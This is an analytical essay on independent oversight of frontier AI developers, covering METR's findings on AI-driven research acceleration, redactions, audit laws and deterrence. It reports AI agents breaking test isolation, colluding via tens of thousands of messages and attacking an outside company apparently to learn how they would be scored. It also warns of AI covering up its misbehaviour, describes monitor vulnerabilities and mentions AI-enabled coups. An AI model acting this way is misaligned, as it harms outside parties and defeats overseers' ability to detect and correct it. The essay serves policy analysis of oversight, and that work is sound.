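The public part of the case rests mainly on a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so that researchers can compare an old model with a new one even if the two took different tests. METR compared how fast the scores had risen before and after October 2025:

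acceleration = yearly rise after October 2025 / yearly rise before October 2025

METR's main estimate of the acceleration was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. An acceleration of 1.9 means that a score that used to rise by 10 points a year now rises by 19. On this measure, Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

The interval understates the uncertainty because it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models in the comparison. The result also depends on how the tasks are spaced on the difficulty scale. The larger the assumed gap between the medium and hardest tasks, the larger the advance when a model starts to solve the hardest ones. With other assumptions about difficulty, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data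 about equally well.

The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Anthropic may also have had a slow period before late 2025, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look fast. Its models now score close to the maximum on more and more of the benchmarks, which leaves less room to measure further improvement.

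Other evidence suggests that 1.9 could be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, and AECI has sometimes understated how much a new model could do in practice.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that including additional unreleased models raised the estimate from Anthropic's earlier figure of about 1.7 to about 1.9. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) An outsider who saw only the released models would have had no good way to tell whether growth had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then returned to its old rate, or had changed lastingly. The newer internal models made a lasting change more likely.

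Overall, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Some members disagreed. The restriction to well-specified tasks is important because benchmarks mostly contain tasks that a computer can grade, while researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth doing.

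METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last and progress depends heavily on compute. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's conclusion is somewhat more believable because it differs from what METR expected.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

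METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. Its best guess, with considerable uncertainty, was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. If progress exactly doubled, the rate without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and staff disagreed about AI's share.

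Most of the contribution came from AI assisting people. One researcher said people often used to skip ideas that would take a day or two to implement, but now try far more of them. METR found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though staff reported "signs of life" there.

Staff who voted with emoji in informal Slack polls said that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR was right to treat this as very loose evidence, given its complaints about a better-designed survey in May. METR also doubted the results of its own survey of 349 technical workers about AI tools available in early 2026, in which the median reported change in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times.

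The gap between 12 and 2 is still less strange than it looks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives an explanation. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version. In her model, a system's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add up. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all of the extra growth. Suppose compute used to supply a share s of the growth. To double the total, algorithms must then improve faster by a factor of

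(2 − s) / (1 − s)

This is 2.5 if compute supplied a third of the old growth and 3 if it supplied half, which matches the range Cotra considers reasonable. She then uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about AI's share.

Better algorithms need both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to speed up by the square of the desired speedup in algorithmic progress, or between 4 and 9 times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra raises the estimate to roughly 10. That is close to the 12 in the polls, but the agreement isn't convincing on its own, because slightly different assumptions would have given 5 or 20.

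METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would clearly prevent further progress in the next twelve months. It had little confidence in this finding because its view of several bottlenecks had changed more than once as Anthropic provided more detail.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Along with the assessment, METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, reading both the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. Brinsa reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version. METR suggested that "roughly two"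 would have been more informative than "less than two".

A figure of 1.97 is less than 2, so an auditor who checked only whether each sentence was true would have passed the public report on that indicator. But most people who read "not yet by a factor of 2" would imagine a figure well below 2, and Anthropic left out its own doubt. METR could see that the public version understated the acceleration only because it had both versions.

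The wording mattered because Anthropic has tied its own rules to this number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". By Cotra's account, the company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In a document for its planned stock market listing in November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

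Cotra reads METR's findings to mean that Anthropic has already crossed the policy's threshold. She may well be right, but METR measures the doubling against the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy measures it against the fastest sustained rate. If that period was unusually slow, progress could be twice as fast as METR's baseline without being twice as fast as the policy's. Settling the question would require historical data, much of which Anthropic has not published.

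### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything in it that was not public, and did so heavily. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

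METR complained that the public now has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Much of the hidden evidence can plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have read it differently, so one team's summary is a poor substitute for the evidence itself. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

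Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, responded on the day of publication. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR was worried about. He stressed that METR had formed its conclusions with complete independence and that many of them matched his own. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

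His second reason is a good one for details that a rival could copy, such as which changes to training worked. The chemical weapons inspectorate lets hosts protect recipes on the same grounds. The reason is weaker for simple totals, such as how fast algorithms have improved overall, although seeing even a total might encourage a rival to invest more. The larger problem is that both reasons would justify the same deletions, so outsiders can't tell which one decided a given case. In 2025 METR examined Anthropic's redactions and judged them justified, but this time it recorded the company's explanation without endorsing it.

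METR's published chart includes the unreleased models, so readers can still redraw the two trend lines under other assumptions. They can also test the released models themselves and compare the public wording of the August report with what METR disclosed about the private one. They cannot check the unreleased models' scores, the 80% estimate or the claim about bottlenecks. The public scores alone allow an acceleration between 1.1 and 2.9, so a reader who settles on 2 is largely trusting METR. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) lists most of these limitations and still considers the central finding significant. That seems fair, since METR had less reason than Anthropic to choose a convenient number.

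A second independent team could read the full 100 pages under the same duty of confidentiality and publish only whether it agreed. That would show whether the conclusion depended on who read the report, without revealing any recipe. thezvi suggests instead that Congress subpoena the report.

### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's work at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 was different because it followed a security incident. In July, while OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking ability, the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) places the attack between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible.

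METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August, 37 days later. It worked from records of the test that OpenAI made available. On its website, METR labels both this investigation and its work at Anthropic a "partnership", but labels its tests of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models "no company involvement".

METR reconstructed in some detail what the agents had done. The roughly 1,200 agents in the test were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would score them, not to steal the answers.

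The counts are the firmest of these findings because each message leaves a record, and two people counting the same records should get the same total. The motive is an interpretation, so METR's word "seemed" is appropriate. Investigators can read the reasoning an agent wrote down, but that reasoning may not reflect everything that led to the action, and the 700 agents may not all have had the same aim.

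The volume of records is a problem in itself. At one minute each, 70,000 messages would take one person about 1,170 hours to read. Six people who did nothing else would need almost five weeks, nearly all the time between OpenAI's discovery and METR's publication. Random sampling would not find rare messages reliably. If ten of them revealed something crucial, a sample of 1,000 would have only a 13% chance of including even one:

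1 − (1 − 10/70,000)^1,000 ≈ 13%

Investigators therefore have to search for particular words or events, or have another AI model do the reading, and either method can miss what nobody thought to look for.

Records of this test also could not show whether agents in other tests had done something similar without anyone noticing. Two weeks after the attack, METR published a list of questions that an outside investigation of AI misbehaviour should answer, along with the access investigators might need and how they should share their findings. In October it added a warning that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour. Investigators who arrive after an incident have little besides logs to work from, and METR wants companies to protect their logging tools as carefully as their most important security systems.

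### Continuous access and investigation after the event

Investigating an event after it happens is easier because everyone agrees that something happened, the investigators know which days and machines to examine, and the company is under pressure to cooperate. METR could describe the Hugging Face attack in precise numbers within weeks. At Anthropic, people with far wider access worked for eleven weeks and produced an estimate of research speed that might be 1.3 or 3. This is mostly because computers had recorded how many agents joined the attack, while the speed of research is a trend that nobody can observe directly.

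But an investigation needs somebody to raise the alarm. In July the victim did, and OpenAI took another four days to trace the attack to itself. A less careful victim might not have noticed the attack, or might never have published anything, and METR would have had nothing to investigate. Nuclear inspectors had the same difficulty before 1991, when nobody outside Iraq had a clear reason to demand to inspect the right buildings at Tuwaitha.

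Evaluators already inside a company can look for problems before anyone raises an alarm. They can compare a private report with a public one, as METR did in the autumn, or notice that a model has been in use for months without any mention of it outside the company. They could also warn about a hazardous test before it begins, though this would help only if the company listened. But their work has no natural end, and their access depends on the company's continued goodwill. An evaluator who expects to be at the same company next year has more to lose by publishing a harsh judgement than an investigator who will leave in a month.

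Both kinds of work involve the company's own monitoring system, which determines which incidents come to light. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, each had one employee spend three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaviour by its internal agents. On 22 October they reported new vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on and before 21 July, the day after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified the fixes.

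## Who appoints, pays and protects the monitor

A company can influence its monitor even without paying it. METR takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI still decides whether METR may return to check the fixes. An outsider can judge a monitor's independence by asking who chooses it, who pays it, who decides what it examines, who controls what it publishes, who can dismiss it, and who protects employees who talk to it.

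A monitor's strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. UNSCOM could search anywhere in Iraq, but it lost much of its credibility because of its ties to foreign intelligence agencies. Anthropic does not pay METR, but it controls how much of METR's evidence the public sees.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen's work for Enron is a well-known failure by an auditor whose client chose and paid it. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after using partnerships to keep debts and losses off its accounts. In 2000 it paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's bookkeeping, Enron complained, and Andersen took him off the account in early 2001. Andersen's staff later shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the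 firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost nearly all its clients.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, explain that the act created a body to investigate and fine the auditors of public companies, and restricted the other services that auditors may sell to their clients. Three former heads of the stock market regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress left that out. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hires the auditor directly.

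In India, researchers were able to study how much difference letting a company choose its auditor makes, by comparing pollution audits done with and without that arrangement. The same comparison is impossible for Enron, because nobody can rerun its audit with an auditor it did not choose.

### The Gujarat trial

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered heavily polluting plants to submit yearly audits, because government inspections did not seem to enforce the pollution limits. Each plant hired a private audit firm. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the court barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, required audit teams to renew their certificates every two years, and allowed the regulator to strike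 off firms that filed false reports.

The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the results were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees. Because plants paid so little, some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported.

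Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a new system among the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, they randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 in the old one.

In the new system, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually about ten days after the audit. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

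These re-checks made systematic lying risky. If an auditor invented the figures for ten plants, and each had a separate 20% chance of a re-check, the chance of at least one re-check would be

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. Only 55.7% of the colleges' readings were within the legal limit, but the auditors had reported 84.5% as compliant. The auditors had therefore falsely cleared about 29% of readings. The new system cut that share by 23.4 percentage points, to about 5%.

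The false readings clustered just below the limit. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors in the old system reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the re-checks found only 19% in that range. An auditor who wants to clear a plant without attracting attention has good reason to report such a figure.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules than under the old ones, so the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors.

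When the researchers measured pollution again about six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the plants in the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the four economists' own research network, gives the reduction as 28%. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The change in air pollution and the rise in the share of readings within the limit were both too small to distinguish from chance.

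The way the regulator responded to violations probably explains why. It warned of closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%, so only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest audit. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system also raised the average effect, which fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings.

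The trial is strong evidence that the whole package made auditors more truthful, but much weaker evidence about which part of it did so. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, though the researchers had not randomised that change. According to J-PAL, Gujarat introduced software in 2015 that assigns auditors to plants at random across the state.

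### What carries over to AI

An auditor who hopes for more work from a client has a reason to please it, whether the client is a textile dyer or an AI developer. The court's safeguards in Gujarat included certificates, term limits and the threat of striking auditors off, but auditors still falsely cleared more than a quarter of the readings. A law that sets standards for auditors but lets companies choose and pay them is closer to Gujarat's old system than to its new one.

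Re-checks are harder to copy in AI monitoring. Two chemists who measure the same outlet should get similar numbers, but a second team assessing Anthropic's acceleration could be as honest as METR's and still settle on 1.5 instead of 1.9. A bonus for agreeing with the second team would encourage the first to guess the second team's estimate.

A regulator could also test AI auditors by secretly planting faults in an AI company's records. Duflo and colleagues mention a proposal for this kind of test by the economist David Rahman, in which the employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. With the help of a few people at the company, the regulator could plant ten faults, such as an unlogged training job or an altered test score. If the auditors found six, the regulator could estimate very roughly that they catch 60% of similar faults. The estimate would be less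 reliable for real violations, which a company would probably hide more carefully.

The Gujarat audits were also on a larger scale, with 42 audit firms in the first year and hundreds of plants. With only five large AI developers, a 20% re-check rate would mean one re-check a year. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time where learning a client's business takes a long time, as it would at an AI company.

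Gujarat's regulator could also shut off a plant's power. More truthful audits would affect an AI company much less if nobody could act on the findings.

### Illinois: annual audits from 2028

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, SB 315, covers companies that have yearly revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10^26 operations. They must hire an auditor every year from 2028.

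Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before final passage, each company writes and publishes a safety framework. The auditor mainly checks whether the company has followed its framework and met the Act's other requirements. The company therefore sets much of the standard for its own audit, and it can get a clean report by faithfully following a weak framework.

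Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not tie the auditor's pay to the audit's result. These rules are sensible, but a company can still choose and pay an auditor it expects to be lenient, and replace it the next year if it proves strict.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Illinois from 2028 | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
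| Who chooses the monitor | The plant | A random draw | The company | Anthropic, with METR's agreement |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | The company | METR's donors |
| Who sets the scope | The court's rules | The court's rules | The Act and the company's framework | Anthropic and METR together |
| Who gets the full findings | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | The company | Anthropic |
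| Can the monitored party replace the monitor? | Yes | No | Yes, every year | Yes |

Illinois auditors will get better access than most voluntary evaluators. The company must show them everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the Act. However, the company may make them read the material on its premises and forbid them to take notes.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain each redaction as far as secrecy permits. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The company must keep it for as long as it deploys a model and for five years afterwards, so a prosecutor might still obtain it through a court. However, the prosecutor would first need a reason to request it, which might be in the redacted text.

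A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A bad report could cost it far more in lost customers if the published, redacted copy still shows what went wrong.

### California, New York and Washington

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on independent evaluation, neither of which requires companies to hire an evaluator. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system in which the state certifies "independent verification organizations". Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says these organizations will need suitable expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

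Under AB 1405, auditors may not negotiate for or accept a job with a company while auditing it, according to a legislative digest on CalMatters. Illinois leaves this conflict of interest mostly to disclosure. The METR employee who discussed a job with Anthropic would have broken the AB 1405 rule if the talks took place during a registered audit. According to the digest, the bill also protects auditors' employees from retaliation when they report certain kinds of wrongdoing, and it lets the state remove an offending auditor from the register.

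New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and California already has a similar law on frontier AI. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that both laws require large developers only to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A company could presumably comply by accurately describing a single short test by an evaluator it chose.

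According to DLA Piper, federal legislators are also considering independent audits in a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The engrossed text of the Illinois bill lets the state accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own only if the federal rules include audits at least as strict, though Congress could still override the state.

The White House Accord is much weaker. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because the accord is voluntary, a company could legally dismiss its auditor after a harsh report, though doing so would break its promise.

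### The European Union's power to choose

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and require the developer to give them access. None of these American laws contains such a power. The Commission can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules on these models. Its powers to enforce these rules began in August 2026.

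Routine evaluation in the EU still depends on the companies. Under the code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable models promise to use qualified outside evaluators. The code excuses them if the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and openly but cannot find anyone qualified. The second exception is realistic, but it means a shortage of evaluators weakens the promise.

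### OpenAI's dismissals

Even a monitor the company did not choose depends on its employees to explain documents and mention problems. On 8 October 2026, three former OpenAI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, published a letter about their dismissal the previous week. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

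Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, without giving details or putting anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He suspected the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied.

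OpenAI gave a different account. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. According to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation.

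Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company may have good reasons not to describe a leak in public, and an employee who passed on secrets without permission would probably be fired almost anywhere. But two of the three say that OpenAI brought up their contact with outside evaluators when it fired them, and OpenAI has not explained publicly what they did wrong. Even if the dismissals were justified, employees who deal with METR now have a reason to tell it less. OpenAI could reduce this effect by agreeing in writing with each evaluator, in advance, on what staff may discuss.

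The letter also urged OpenAI to keep the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to admit outside evaluators. Korbak and Balesni feared that the company would use the firings as a reason to pull back from METR. According to KJZZ, OpenAI replied that it was still committed to bringing in evaluators and agreed with the letter's recommendations. METR's October findings on OpenAI's monitoring system provide little evidence about METR's access since the firings, because they concerned the system as it stood in July. A signed contract naming the evaluators, their access and a starting date would be much better evidence than a repeated promise.

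### Whistleblower laws and outside evaluators

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report wrongdoing to the authorities, but an employee talking to an evaluator may not know of any wrongdoing and may simply be answering a question.

The Illinois act protects safety staff who have reasonable cause to believe that their company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger. The protection covers reports to the state, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The engrossed text does not list outside evaluators or the auditor that the act requires, so an employee who reports a hidden project to the auditor has less clear protection than one who reports it to the attorney general. Legislators could fix this by adding the auditor to the list.

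Illinois's law improves on other states' laws in its rules for reporting concerns inside the company. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that large developers must run an anonymous reporting system and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

California's frontier law, which covers OpenAI's safety staff, protects reports to almost the same list of recipients as Illinois's law. It also lets staff sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees, according to Wilson Sonsini. To use it, Korbak or Balesni would probably have to show that OpenAI fired them for a protected report, such as a warning to a manager about a serious danger, and talking to METR would not be enough.

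### METR's credits and the supply of evaluators

METR refuses payment, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest but not every financial tie. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, reports that the Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free. METR could not easily have read all the agents' messages without an AI model, so a developer that can withdraw such help has some influence over how thorough an investigation can be.

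The model also came from the same family as those that took part in the attack, so it might overlook misbehaviour that it shares with them. A rival company's model would have avoided this, but OpenAI's confidential records would then have passed through a competitor's computers. METR could keep the records private by running an openly available model on its own machines, though that model might be less capable.

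Donors can stop funding a monitor, and they may prefer dramatic research to the same routine audit every year. METR, for example, received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic donors.

Money will not quickly produce more evaluators. METR plans to have six work inside Anthropic. Doing the same at five large developers would take 30 people with skills for which those developers pay very high salaries. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, Illinois has allowed about a year and a half to build the expertise its audits need. If too few firms are ready by 2028, companies may turn to general auditing firms that can check whether the paperwork is complete but not whether a dangerous test was done properly.

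### State inspectors, chosen evaluators or a pooled fund

State inspectors have the strongest powers, since a company cannot dismiss them and faces legal consequences if it refuses them entry. But they may still do poor work. Gujarat's court introduced private audits because state inspections appeared to have failed. Governments may also struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and those that want their companies to lead the world have a reason to play down bad findings.

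Evaluators chosen by the company can start sooner and may learn more from willing staff. METR has contradicted both Anthropic and OpenAI, so this arrangement can produce honest criticism. Its weakness is that a company can invite its critics less often without the public hearing about it.

Under a pooled fund, as in the Gujarat trial, a company would neither choose its auditor nor pay it directly. The engrossed text of the Illinois Act already requires large developers to pay a share of the state's costs in running it. Legislators could raise this fee to cover audits and let a state agency assign the auditors. If 30 evaluators cost $500,000 each a year, including computing, five companies sharing the cost would pay $3 million each, or 0.6% of revenue for the smallest company covered. Administration would cost extra. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*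 (2025) records an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year to run an earlier version of that state's auditor programme.

A fund would need a law like Illinois's to guarantee auditors access to the companies. It would also need a board that the companies do not control, or they would regain their influence over who audits them. Rival governments would have little reason to trust auditors assigned by an American state agency.

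Within one country, a pooled fund backed by a legal right of access looks like the best of the three. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, METR might still evaluate many of the same companies at first, but a company that disliked METR's report could no longer end the arrangement.

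## Whether transparency reduces misuse

Even an auditor that no company can dismiss is worth paying for only if its findings change what people do. Supporters of monitoring usually hope it will reduce misuse, such as building a weapon in secret, breaking a treaty or using an AI system to seize power. They reason that misuse generally needs secrecy or surprise, that transparency makes misuse more likely to be discovered, and that others will respond when it is. People who expect to be discovered and to face a response have less to gain from misuse.

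### The deterrence condition

Suppose a developer would gain B from a violation that nobody discovers and lose S if somebody catches it. If the detection probability is p, cheating pays only while

(1 − p)B > pS

A rational actor can expect no gain from cheating once the probability of detection, p, reaches B/(B + S), where B is the benefit of cheating undetected and S is the loss from being caught. If B is 10 and S is 40, the threshold is 20%, so monitors could miss four out of five violations and still deter a rational actor from cheating.

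The probability p is the chance of detecting a violation at any point while it lasts, so slow projects are easier to deter. If monitors have a 2% chance of noticing a secret project each month, they have a 38% chance of noticing one that takes two years, but only a 2% chance of noticing one that finishes within a month.

Very large prizes make deterrence much harder. If B rises to 1,000 and S stays at 40, p has to reach 96%. A government that expects advanced AI to make it stronger than all its rivals might also expect that none of them could punish it afterwards, so S would be smallest when B was largest.

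Two political scientists, Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use a more realistic condition, in which cheating takes time to succeed. In each period the cheat spends k on trying to arm and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, the rival notices it with probability τ. A cheat that succeeds or gets caught loses R, the reward its rival was giving it for keeping the agreement. Leaving out the discount on future gains, cheating does not pay if

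[λ + τ(1 − λ)]R ≥ λG − k

where G is how much better off the cheat would be armed than punished. With R = 10, G = 60, k = 0.2 and λ = 5%, the rival has to notice at least 24% of failed attempts. If λ doubles to 10% and nothing else changes, it has to notice 53%. AI systems that speed up weapons research would raise λ, so monitoring that was good enough one year might not be good enough the next.

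### Misuse in the open

Transparency has more effect on plans that would fail if others learned of them early, such as a surprise attack or a smuggling operation, than on misuse that doesn't need secrecy. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts how, in 2023, Russia openly suspended its part in the transparency arrangements of New START, a nuclear arms treaty with the United States. A government that uses AI to watch its own citizens may even want them to know, because people who feel watched are easier to control.

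Transparency exposes a violation only if the violation appears in what the developer reveals and somebody looks for it. UNSCOM needed import records to expose Iraq's false declarations. A developer that knows which records outsiders will read can also move the violation somewhere those records don't cover.

### When nobody responds

The weakest premise is that governments will respond to a discovered violation. Suppose they respond only with probability r, and the violator otherwise keeps its gain. Deterrence then requires p × r to reach B/(B + S). In the example with a 20% threshold, if governments respond 25% of the time, monitors must catch 80% of violations. If governments respond less than 20% of the time, even perfect detection does not deter violations.

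Governments are often slow to respond to violations, as the IAEA's Board was over Iran. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically "loath to call out" violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. It says Washington also keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The institute treats this as a reason to distrust arms control, but it is at least as good a reason to decide how to respond to violations before signing an agreement.

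Some governments have better reasons to keep proof of cheating secret. Coe and Vaynman describe a "disclosure dilemma", in which publishing the proof may show the cheat how to avoid detection next time, or persuade other members that keeping the agreement is pointless.

The best experimental evidence on whether transparency reduces misuse is the Gujarat trial, where honest audits reduced pollution mainly at plants the regulator was likely to shut down. Penalties for AI companies are still small. If a company saves $10 million by ignoring its own safety framework, and getting caught means losing those savings and paying the $1 million Illinois penalty for a first violation, the probability of detection has to reach 10/11, or about 91%, to remove the financial incentive. Lost customers might raise the cost of a violation, but neither the company nor the regulator can count on that.

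An agreement could make part of the response automatic, such as suspending chip deliveries when a country refuses an inspection. Automatic responses work best for refusals, which are hard to mistake, and worst for ambiguous findings, many of which would be false alarms.

### Reassurance and early warning

Transparency can also help by reassuring people who would otherwise build something dangerous out of fear. In 1947 Newsweek quoted Albert Einstein as saying he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

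*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives a Cold War example. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959. The United States hurried to catch up. It had 40 of these missiles by 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had four.

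Better information in 1957 might have prevented some of this, but probably not all. The Americans learned in 1961 that they were ahead, but still went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965 because the factories, budgets and plans were already in place.

Transparency can also help a government that can't stop a developer, because learning of a new danger a year early gives it time to prepare defences. A rival's abrupt decision to stop sharing information can also serve as a warning, but it may come late. Russia suspended the New START arrangements a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

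### Small groups with powerful systems

The danger may also come from within a government or company, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. People who seize power have always needed the help of soldiers and officials, some of whom disobey orders or reveal the plan. AI systems that could do the same work would remove this check.

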